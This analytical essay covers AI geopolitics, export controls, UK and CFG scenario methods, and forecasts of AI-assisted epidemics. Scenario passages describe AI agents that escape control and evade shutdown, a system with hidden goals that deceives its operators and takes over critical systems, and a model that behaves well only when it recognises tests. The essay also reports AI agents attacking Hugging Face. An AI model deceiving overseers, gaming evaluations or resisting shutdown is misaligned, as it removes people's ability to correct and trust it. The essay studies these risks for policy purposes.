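Official Chinese statements now express more concern about AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

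But the *Qiushi* essay, which some readers take as the journal's own view, does not call for a slowdown. Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of AI it warns about. Zhipu (Z.ai), for example, wants its next model to train itself fully, according to jacquesthibs. Both governments now acknowledge some shared danger, but neither has offered to slow development.

### Taiwan and the chip supply chain

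Making an AI chip involves several countries, and a few companies dominate the hardest steps. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC makes the processors and joins them to the memory, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. It now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but its newest methods are still in Taiwan.

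A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the growth in AI computing power, though existing data centres would keep running. If that power triples each year, a year without new chips would leave the world with a third of what it would otherwise have had. American companies would lose the most, because they buy most of the chips.

This dependence gives the United States a strong reason to protect Taiwan and has given China a reason not to disrupt the factories there. Export controls weaken China's reason, because the less China can buy from Taiwan and the more it makes at home, the less it would lose if Taiwanese production stopped. This effect is probably small compared with the other costs of a war, but it works against efforts to prevent one.

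### How export controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds, or the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC therefore needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even though the chip never enters the United States.

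Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid much of this by renting banned chips in another country. The American government moved to stop this practice in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around restrictions on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had used such loopholes for years.

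| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for Nvidia's H200 | Allow China to buy this chip case by case, but nothing more advanced | In force |
| Remote-access rule | Requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China | In force since 19 November |
| Wider licensing | Covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies | In force since 19 November |
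| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months | Not yet law |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details of the November rule. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders plan to attach three export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bills gained momentum from questions about whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law. A fixed ban would matter because presidents can change licensing policy quickly. Trump had agreed to allow H200 sales as recently as December 2025.

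In July, China called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have probably limited how much computing power China has. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies combined owned about a fifth as much computing power as Google. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was producing about 5% as much as Nvidia, and he expected that share to fall. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

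The effect on models is much smaller. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a fifth of a rival's compute should be about a year behind. The best Chinese open-weight models trail released American ones by two to ten months, depending on the test. Distillation partly explains why the lag is shorter than expected from the compute gap, as do chips smuggled in or rented abroad, which ownership figures can miss. Chinese developers have also become good at getting results from less hardware. A chip shortage may hurt them more by limiting how many customers they can serve and how many research agents they can run.

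Critics argue that the export controls defeat their own purpose by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Sales that shift to Chinese chipmakers give them money to improve their chips.

Recent events weaken this argument. Bessent reported that Chinese companies ordered few H200s once Washington allowed it, because China was building up its own chips. If the controls were the main reason for China's self-reliance, these companies should have bought many. China had also begun to subsidise its chip industry years before 2022. The controls have probably sped up a policy that would exist anyway, and selling more chips now would add to China's computing power without ending that policy.

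Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but limits on equipment support his view. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories need more steps to make fine circuits and waste more chips. Export controls therefore look more like a way to gain a few years than a lasting barrier, and their value depends on what the United States does with those years.

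### Who gains from a centralised project

RAND, an American research organisation, published eight scenarios in 2025 in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and in which countries or groups gain power.

If a government or a close alliance controls development, it can keep the strongest systems for its own military and economy and choose which partners to supply. The gains then go mainly to whichever state develops these systems first, which might be the United States or a rival. If many companies build comparable systems, no government can keep the advantage for long. Companies, smaller states and armed groups gain instead, and even a leading state may become less secure.

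Centralisation therefore raises the stakes of the race for every country rather than favouring any one of them. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of the consequences. If five companies have half enmity towards one another, *µ* is 1.5, and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 54%. If governments merge the companies into two national projects with full enmity, the chance falls only to 52%, because the greater hostility cancels nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. A single project that included both powers would end the race between them, but neither government has proposed one.

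### Countries without leading developers

Most countries will have to get advanced AI from other countries. They can pay for access to American models, run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, or do both. Open models protect them from a supplier that raises its prices or cuts them off, but only if they have enough chips to run the models.

Under the November export rule, a Malaysian company that wants to fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips needs an American licence, while a qualifying American company may not need one for the same project. Malaysia can still host the data centre and collect some tax and wages, but the rule makes it more likely that Americans will own the computers and decide who may use them.

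A country has more influence if it controls something the leading AI countries need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC and South Korea has its memory makers. But a country can't easily use this influence against a country it relies on for protection. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China largely because the United States pressed it to.

The EU's large market means its rules can affect foreign developers even without a frontier developer of its own. In September it called for global rules. The UK gains some influence through the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which American companies allow to test unreleased models, but this access depends on the companies' consent and sometimes on the US government's approval. Smaller countries can pool purchases or share computing centres, which would get them better prices but would not make them frontier developers.

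Countries that do not lead in AI also face risks they cannot control. A disaster, or a war between the leading countries, would harm them too, but they do not take part in the dialogue between the United States and China.

### What makes cooperation possible

The usual argument for racing to develop AI treats the competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that this argument overstates the benefits of racing and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

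If a state that races alone also risks losing control of its AI, its payoff might be 2 rather than 4. Each state then prefers caution as long as it believes the other is cautious. They can agree out of self-interest, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing. If Chinese leaders believe the *Qiushi* warning, they have a selfish motive for restraint. But a state could also publish such a warning to encourage its rivals to slow down, so the warning alone is weak evidence.

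A leading state can also share other discoveries with a follower that agrees to give up one dangerous technology, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes. When the rewards for leading are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Such a deal would be hard to arrange now because the United States is tightening controls on what China can learn and buy.

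Verification is easiest for large training runs, which need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check that the snapshots match. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

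This works only for chips the inspectors know about. A secret data centre would escape inspection, though its power supply and chip purchases might reveal it. An agreement would also have to lower its compute limits as algorithms improve. And inspectors might learn secrets that either country would want to protect. Such a system would need years of work on secure hardware, and neither the September nor the November agreement provides for it.

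Promises about military AI are harder to check, because an army can change a weapon's software within minutes. A human can also be present without deciding much, as when an officer approves 200 targets in an hour, with an average of 18 seconds for each.

Narrow technical agreements need less trust. The incident channel, for example, could be useful even if neither side believes the other's promises. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, which would give the United States a strong reason to send one. The two sides still have to decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and officials may hesitate to admit a failure to a rival.

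Sharing test methods also benefits both the United States and China, since neither gains if the other loses control of a model. But a country can also use a test for cyberattack skills to measure its progress in building models that have them, so sharing will probably work best for tests of deception and resistance to human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unresolved tariff disputes will take some of their attention away from AI.

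## How a change in one factor moves the others

Rivalry between states can lead companies to develop AI faster and test it less. The other factors also affect one another, so a government that changes one will usually change several. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. Four of them form two pairs, with AI equally capable in both scenarios of each pair, so comparing the two can show how the other factors interact.

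### Equal capability, different outcomes

GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six factors, where 1 and 5 are the lowest and highest outcomes it considered plausible for 2030.

| Scenario | Capability | Access and ownership | Security | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
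| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A low score for access and ownership means that a few companies and countries dominate. The security score combines how reliably AI systems stay under control with how well defences work against malicious users. It measures results, so it could fall even if a developer took more precautions, because the developer's models might also become harder to control.

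In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy.

Part of the difference comes from the supply of computing power. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI has outgrown power grids and data centres, so firms must choose where to use it. Laws and social expectations also keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. In Transformation Economy, better algorithms, more energy and more chips have made AI much cheaper than an employee. Firms that automate undercut those that don't, and slower firms accept legal risks to catch up.

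Consumer spending then widens the gap. In Augmented Growth, workers who use AI earn more and spend some of the extra pay in sectors such as hospitality and construction, which creates jobs there. In Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, many at lower pay. Suppose firms replace 10% of workers, all on average pay, and half of them find jobs that pay 20% less. Total pay falls by 6%, and shops and restaurants lose customers. GO-Science expects this drop in spending to cancel almost all the growth that advanced AI would otherwise bring. Ownership adds to the UK's losses, because two American companies hold nearly the whole market and much of the profit goes abroad.

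The lag between open-weight and closed models is one sign of which scenario is closer. It is around 18 months in Transformation Economy, compared with two to ten months, depending on the test, in late 2026.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier also have the same capability score, but they differ sharply on misuse. In Open Frontier, a conflict has made computing power scarce, and businesses turn to open-weight models because they are cheaper to run. Criminals can download the same models and remove their safeguards. Attacks on infrastructure become frequent and raise tensions between states. In Slow Burn, access is narrower and defences generally keep up with attacks, so cyberattacks cause no major escalation.

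The scenarios also differ in how firms use AI agents. In Slow Burn, firms restrict what agents can do, and a typical failure is a deleted email. In Open Frontier, firms often give agents much more access, and occasionally one escapes control, gathers resources and evades shutdown. Equally capable systems could in principle produce such different outcomes, because loss of control requires opportunity as well as capability, but the scenarios assume that the extra access would provide enough opportunity.

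The other five scores all differ within each pair, so neither pair isolates a single cause. The outcomes are also GO-Science's reasoning about what would happen. The pairs make a good case that capability alone does not determine the outcome, but they cannot show how much each of the other factors contributes.

### The links between the factors

For each factor, GO-Science describes which outcomes for the other factors are likely to accompany it, and why. The table below turns these descriptions into directed links. A link is reinforcing if a rise in the first factor raises the second, opposing if it lowers the second, and ambiguous if there are serious reasons to expect either.

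| From | To | Type of link | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Access | Ambiguous | Fast progress favours companies with the most compute, but open models have recently narrowed the gap despite it |
| Capability | Security | Opposing | Safety measures tend to lag behind new capabilities |
| Capability | Use | Reinforcing | People and firms use better systems more |
| Capability | Job losses | Reinforcing | Better systems can replace more workers |
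| Capability | Cooperation | Ambiguous | Powerful systems may start an arms race or bring states together |
| Access | Security | Ambiguous | Users can remove safeguards from open models, but outsiders can also test them more thoroughly |
| Access | Use | Ambiguous | Open models make adoption cheaper, but a few large companies could also achieve it |
| Access | Cooperation | Opposing | States find it harder to agree rules for models that nobody controls |
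| Security | Use | Reinforcing | People and firms are more willing to use systems they consider secure |
| Security | Job losses | Reinforcing | Secure systems need less supervision |
| Security | Cooperation | Ambiguous | Good security usually accompanies cooperation, but failures can prompt it |
| Use | Job losses | Reinforcing | AI has to be widely used to replace many workers |
| Cooperation | Capability | Opposing | Without cooperation, states race to develop dangerous capabilities |
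| Cooperation | Security | Reinforcing | Global safety standards require agreement |
| Cooperation | Use | Reinforcing | Cooperation limits large-scale misuse and builds trust |

Which factor moves the other is partly a matter of interpretation, because two factors can change together without either causing the other. For example, heavy spending by large companies could both raise capability and concentrate ownership.

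Experts have changed their view of how access relates to use. In the workshops for the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, they paired high use with tightly controlled access because they thought big companies were better at getting people to adopt a technology. The 2026 edition pairs high use with wide access, though it allows for the opposite. Both pairings are plausible, since ChatGPT spread as a closed product while some American companies have turned to Chinese open models.

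No link in the table starts from job losses. The scenarios suggest there should be one, since in Transformation Economy AI becomes the decisive political issue and populist parties campaign against it. If voters then forced governments to restrict automation, the job losses caused by wide use of AI would in turn reduce that use. Leaving out this link makes mass unemployment look harder to stop than it may be.

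### Capability, rivalry and weaker safety

When a change in one factor comes back to it through others, the links form a loop. If the loop contains an even number of opposing links, or none, the change returns in the same direction and grows. If it contains an odd number, the change returns reversed and shrinks. A simple formula gives the total effect:

*Total change = initial change ÷ (1 − g)*

Here *g* is the fraction of a change that returns after one pass through the loop. The loop doubles the initial change if *g* is 0.5 and reduces it by a third if *g* is −0.5. *g* must reach 1 for the change to keep growing until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured *g* for the loops described here.

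The loop between capability and rivalry works as follows:

1. A developer in one country builds a model that offers a clear military or economic advantage.
2. A rival state fears that it will fall behind permanently. In Take-Off, even a small lead could let one state disable another's defences with cyberattacks.
3. Both states speed up development, shorten tests and put models into critical systems sooner.
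4. The faster work, increasingly done by AI, produces the next advantage, and the cycle starts again with weaker precautions.

Greater AI capability reduces cooperation between states, and less cooperation raises capability further, so this loop amplifies an initial advance. Security gets worse because safety measures have less time to catch up and states agree on fewer of them.

Take-Off describes an extreme case of this loop. The leading American system acquires hidden goals during training and gains control of critical systems. Its operators dismiss warning signs, partly because of the race and partly because the system deceives them. Incidents look isolated, and each repair seems to work.

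The link from capability to rivalry is the easiest to question, as the table marks it as ambiguous. Capability rose quickly in 2026, but the United States and China still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington also tightened its export controls in November, so rivalry and cooperation grew at the same time. Weak safety can also slow a competitor, as OpenAI's two-week training pause in July showed. The loop is a danger, but these effects make it less certain to escalate out of control.

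### Safety, trust and wider delegation

Better safety can also lead people to take more risk. A bank might first let an AI agent draft payments for a clerk to check. After a year without a serious mistake, it might let the agent make small payments alone, and later large ones. Each step saves money and gives the agent more opportunity to do damage.

AISI has found early signs of this shift in finance. It examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools and sorted them by how much autonomy they allow. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let AI systems transfer assets and trade rather than only read and analyse data. The study looked at what the interfaces permit, which may be more than most users allow in practice.

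Whether total harm falls depends on which grows faster, safety or delegation:

*Failures = tasks delegated × failure rate*

Suppose an agent fails at one task in 1,000 and a firm gives it 100,000 tasks a year, so it fails 100 times a year. A new version fails at only one task in 5,000, so the firm gives it a million tasks a year, and it fails 200 times. The agent has become five times as reliable, but the number of failures has doubled. The average failure may also do more harm if the firm now gives the agent more important tasks. The firm could still be better off, because it gets ten times as much work done.

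Trust in AI depends on the failures people notice. As people delegate more, they usually check less, so they notice a smaller share of the failures. Trust can then keep growing after safety has stopped improving. In Transformation Economy, people override AI less and less, and in Take-Off they approve recommendations they barely understand. A single public disaster could quickly reverse this trust, but by then a firm may no longer have staff who can do the work it delegated.

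The evidence on how much trust affects use is mixed. GO-Science cites Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), who found that people accept self-driving cars only if they are significantly safer than ordinary ones, and Föyen and colleagues (2025), who found that 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better. But many people use AI to find information they say they don't trust. Open Frontier likewise has more use and worse security than Slow Burn. Distrust probably matters most where a person gives up control, as in a driverless car, and least where the system is easy to try and mistakes are easy to undo.

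Safety research also affects employment. An AI system that needs constant supervision can help an accountant but not replace one. If safety research removes the need for supervision, employers have less reason to keep the accountant. Transformation Economy has a security score of 4, so its unemployment is high partly because the systems work as intended.

### Incidents, alarm and cooperation

Poor safety can eventually lead to better safety if a serious incident alarms governments enough to cooperate. Governments agree on standards, developers follow them, and incidents become rarer. This loop tends to correct the original problem because it has one opposing link, in which lower security increases cooperation. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents prompt rapid progress on technical safety and international standards. The correction is incomplete because states cannot easily confirm that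 others comply. It may also weaken over time, since rules look less necessary after years without an incident.

An incident can instead make states more hostile, especially if they blame one another for it. AI-enabled attacks have this effect in Open Frontier. The loop then reverses, as poor security reduces cooperation, which makes security worse.

*The future of AI*, a set of fictional scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes how major powers could first ignore attacks made with an open model and later restrict such models. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model with new protections against tampering. A research group breaks the protections in December 2027, and hackers use the altered model against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Major powers often ignore attacks on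 their rivals. Then hackers compromise thousands of American servers, and the shutdown costs billions. The United States, the EU and China hastily pass similar laws against publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the next AI summit still attracts mostly Western countries.

The governments in this story agree on a narrow rule that each of them wants anyway, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. In another of the Centre's scenarios, "Diplomacy", a major incident slows the growth of training runs. In one ending, progress is steady and under control, while in the other, competition resumes and the pause breaks down. The stories help trace how an incident might affect policy, but they are not evidence that it would.

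Delay is another weakness. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and governments take two years to turn an incident into working rules, AI will be able to handle tasks 64 times as long by the time the rules are in place. Those rules may not fit the systems they are meant to control.

There are few real cases to go on. The US–China incident channel followed about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the timing alone does not show that the attack prompted it. An incident is more likely to lead to cooperation between states if investigators can quickly establish who or what caused it and several states see that the same could happen to them.

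### How analysts choose a few scenarios from many combinations

Six factors can combine in too many ways to describe them all. Both organisations narrowed down the combinations with general morphological analysis. In this method, analysts list the factors and a few possible values for each, generate every combination, remove those that are contradictory or make no sense, and choose a varied set from the rest.

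The number of combinations is the product of the number of values for each factor, so five factors with two values each produce 32. Analysts can save work by checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations, because an impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. Nine factors with two values each produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs.

For its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 uncertainties into five factors and gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these were gradual improvement under human oversight and an early form of AGI that can set its own goals. The team tested each outcome against every other and cut the 32 possible combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team reintroduced intermediate outcomes when it wrote the full scenarios.

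The method can keep combinations that few people would think of. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, but they still chose "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scores 5 on both capability and access. To make this plausible, the scenario has open-source developers combine several narrower systems into powerful agents, a method the large companies had not fully anticipated.

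CFG narrowed 25 parameters to nine, aiming for each to matter to major decisions and be as independent of the others as possible. It dropped public backlash because it mainly acts through other parameters, and job losses because they mainly result from those parameters. GO-Science later gave one of these dropped factors its own score.

CFG then turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for automated AI research is "yes" if agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster. For strategic AI rivalry, it is "yes" if the American and Chinese governments have both launched very large projects to gain a decisive advantage over each other. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

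One exclusion combines these two parameters. CFG ruled out a strategic rivalry without automated AI research because it thought governments would not give AI such high priority unless AI was producing very rapid gains. The other seven parameters can still vary freely, so the exclusion removes 2⁷, or 128, combinations and leaves 384.

The reason is open to challenge, because governments can race to build something that doesn't exist yet. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. A yes-or-no answer about automated research can't capture what governments expect. If this objection is right, a quarter of all combinations were ruled out because of one doubtful judgement.

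CFG's four exclusions leave 210 combinations. The team wanted only about ten stories, to avoid overwhelming readers, so it made most of the remaining cuts by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones mattered. It then revised the stories on advice from 20 outside experts. Some doubted that an arms race would end in open conflict, so the team added a second ending in which the rivalry continues without war. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

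### Where judgement decides the result

Logic explains only some of the exclusions. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, although it considered them plausible. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. This exclusion also removed a quarter of the combinations.

The choice affects what readers can learn. Someone who wants to know what would be lost by banning open models needs to see a future in which those models turn out mostly harmless. One ending, "A bright winter", comes close, because cheap open models are widely used and no catastrophe occurs. But in that story progress has stalled, and companies mainly publish their older or smaller models.

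Two conditions can seem contradictory only because of an unstated assumption. CFG ruled out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every competitor, with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there was an international agreement. The two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, because the United States then has no lead.

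Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. That avoids false precision, but makes it harder to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a £10 billion loss in only one scenario, it pays for itself on average only if that scenario has more than a 10% chance of happening. Five scenarios do not necessarily have a 20% chance each. A detailed scenario is also less likely than any one of its parts. If the first of six outcomes has a 50% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all six happening is only 16%.

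GO-Science also leaves out new UK government policies, so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. In Transformation Economy, the UK therefore suffers recession-level unemployment without any new government response, which makes the scenario harsher than a forecast would be. The rule is hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, for example, the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, adopt shared safety standards.

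The clearest evidence of judgement is how much the scores changed between editions. Four of the five 2023 scenarios have a direct successor in the 2026 set:

| 2023 scenario and its successor | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
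| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

The fifth scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for both capability and access, 2 for use, and 1 for both safety and cooperation. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

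Ten of the 20 scores in the table changed, and GO-Science explains six of the changes. One of these explanations describes Slow Burn's access score as rising to 2, but the score in the scenario itself is 3.

The largest change is the fall in the safety score from 4 to 1 in the most extreme scenario. GO-Science wanted the score to reflect the story better and to include themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI. The two stories differ less than their scores do. In the 2023 version, the system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators suspect that it behaves well only because it recognises the tests. In the 2026 version, the reader learns that the system is deceiving people. The people in both stories see reassuring results, so a 4 could describe what they observe and a 1 what is actually happening.

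Capability scores are even harder to compare, because the scale has moved. The lowest score in the 2026 edition describes systems that outperform experts at programming and cybersecurity. In AI Disappoints, which was at the slow end of what experts thought plausible in 2023, the systems of 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. Progress had overtaken that scenario by late 2026, when AI agents could already finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

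The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has since assumed high AI capability in its own planning and worked only with the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios.

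## One interaction in numbers: forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Scenarios need probabilities to show how much a safety measure reduces risk as models become more capable. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) made a rare attempt to estimate these probabilities for one danger, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They asked forecasters for the yearly risk under different assumptions about what AI can do, who can obtain a model's weights and which safety measures apply.

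### The forecasts

For its study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent accidents and attacks with dangerous organisms, and invited 22 generalists with strong results in forecasting contests. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the risk for 2028, then again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability. The table gives the median expert's answers.

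| Condition | Risk in 2028 | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safety measures on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a risk of 0.3% means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% means at least 1,500.

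The experts gave a higher risk for an AI model that passes a written test than for one that has already enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, although the second seems much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, since only 46 people answered. The experts may also have thought that a model with the expertise to pass the test would help trained scientists as well as novices.

### Conditions that AI has already met

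The median participant expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

Read literally, the study now implies a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question after o3 had passed the test, the median answer was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The participants were different, and the definition was slightly wider because it included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the result suggests that when people are asked to imagine AI passing a test, they imagine a more dangerous world than the one in which it actually passes.

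No published evidence shows that AI has met the influenza condition, which concerns what people can do in a laboratory rather than what a model can write.

### How much of the added risk the measures remove

The 0.4% estimate belongs to the influenza scenario, so the right comparison is with 1.25%, not 1.5%:

*Share of added risk removed = (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%*

Two of the measures apply to AI developers, who keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The third applies to companies that make DNA, which major economies require by law to screen their customers and orders.

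The 89% is the combined effect of the AI measures and the screening. If the two worked independently and equally well, each would cut the total risk by about 43%, and either alone would leave it at about 0.7%. The actual split could be quite different. Screening also stops people who never use AI, so some of its benefit may come from reducing the original 0.3%.

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured defences on both sides, but those on the AI side are only partly in place. Capable open-weight models follow closed ones within months, and nobody can recall them once they are released. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models and warns that these safeguards offer little practical security if capable open models are permissive.

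Closed models also leave governments more options. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the requested DNA resembles that of a dangerous organism. Screening is a practical safeguard because a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex synthetic DNA, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

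The institute estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. Coverage below 100% can work if a malicious buyer does not know which suppliers screen and fears being reported. Much of the protection would disappear if it became known which suppliers do not screen.

Two decades of encouraging voluntary screening have not produced enough coverage. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the US Senate, where it went to committee. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening.

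California is considering a similar bill, but an article in The Scientist argues that separate state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. It also points out that screening works best against threats that resemble known ones, so a legal duty to screen would need better technology. Neither bill would bind foreign suppliers, whereas the forecasters assumed that all major economies had such laws.

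### What a median can support

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Experts and generalists gave similar answers in the 2025 study, but in an earlier forecasting tournament they disagreed about engineered pathogens. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that experts put the risk of human extinction from these pathogens at 1%, while generalists put it at 0.01%. The two groups nearly agreed about catastrophes from natural pathogens, at 0.85% and 1%. Forecasters have many natural epidemics to learn from, but very few engineered ones.

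A median also ignores how extreme the highest answers are. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 1.3%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has good reason to look at both, since the forecaster who answered 5% might be right.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%. If the risk is constant, the chance of a decade without one is 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%.

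The forecasts are more useful as ratios. The experts thought that the AI capabilities in the table would multiply the risk by four or five. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* found an increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year for attacks by individuals and very small groups, which is nearly sevenfold. The range for the 1.0% figure was 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, a sixfold increase.

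This agreement is weaker than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Luca Righetti wrote the report and co-wrote the 2025 study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the reviewers' survey. The estimates support the view that AI could increase the risk several-fold and that the measures are worth having. But a finance ministry could not use them to determine whether the measures prevent 100 expected deaths a year or 10,000.

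### A laboratory trial

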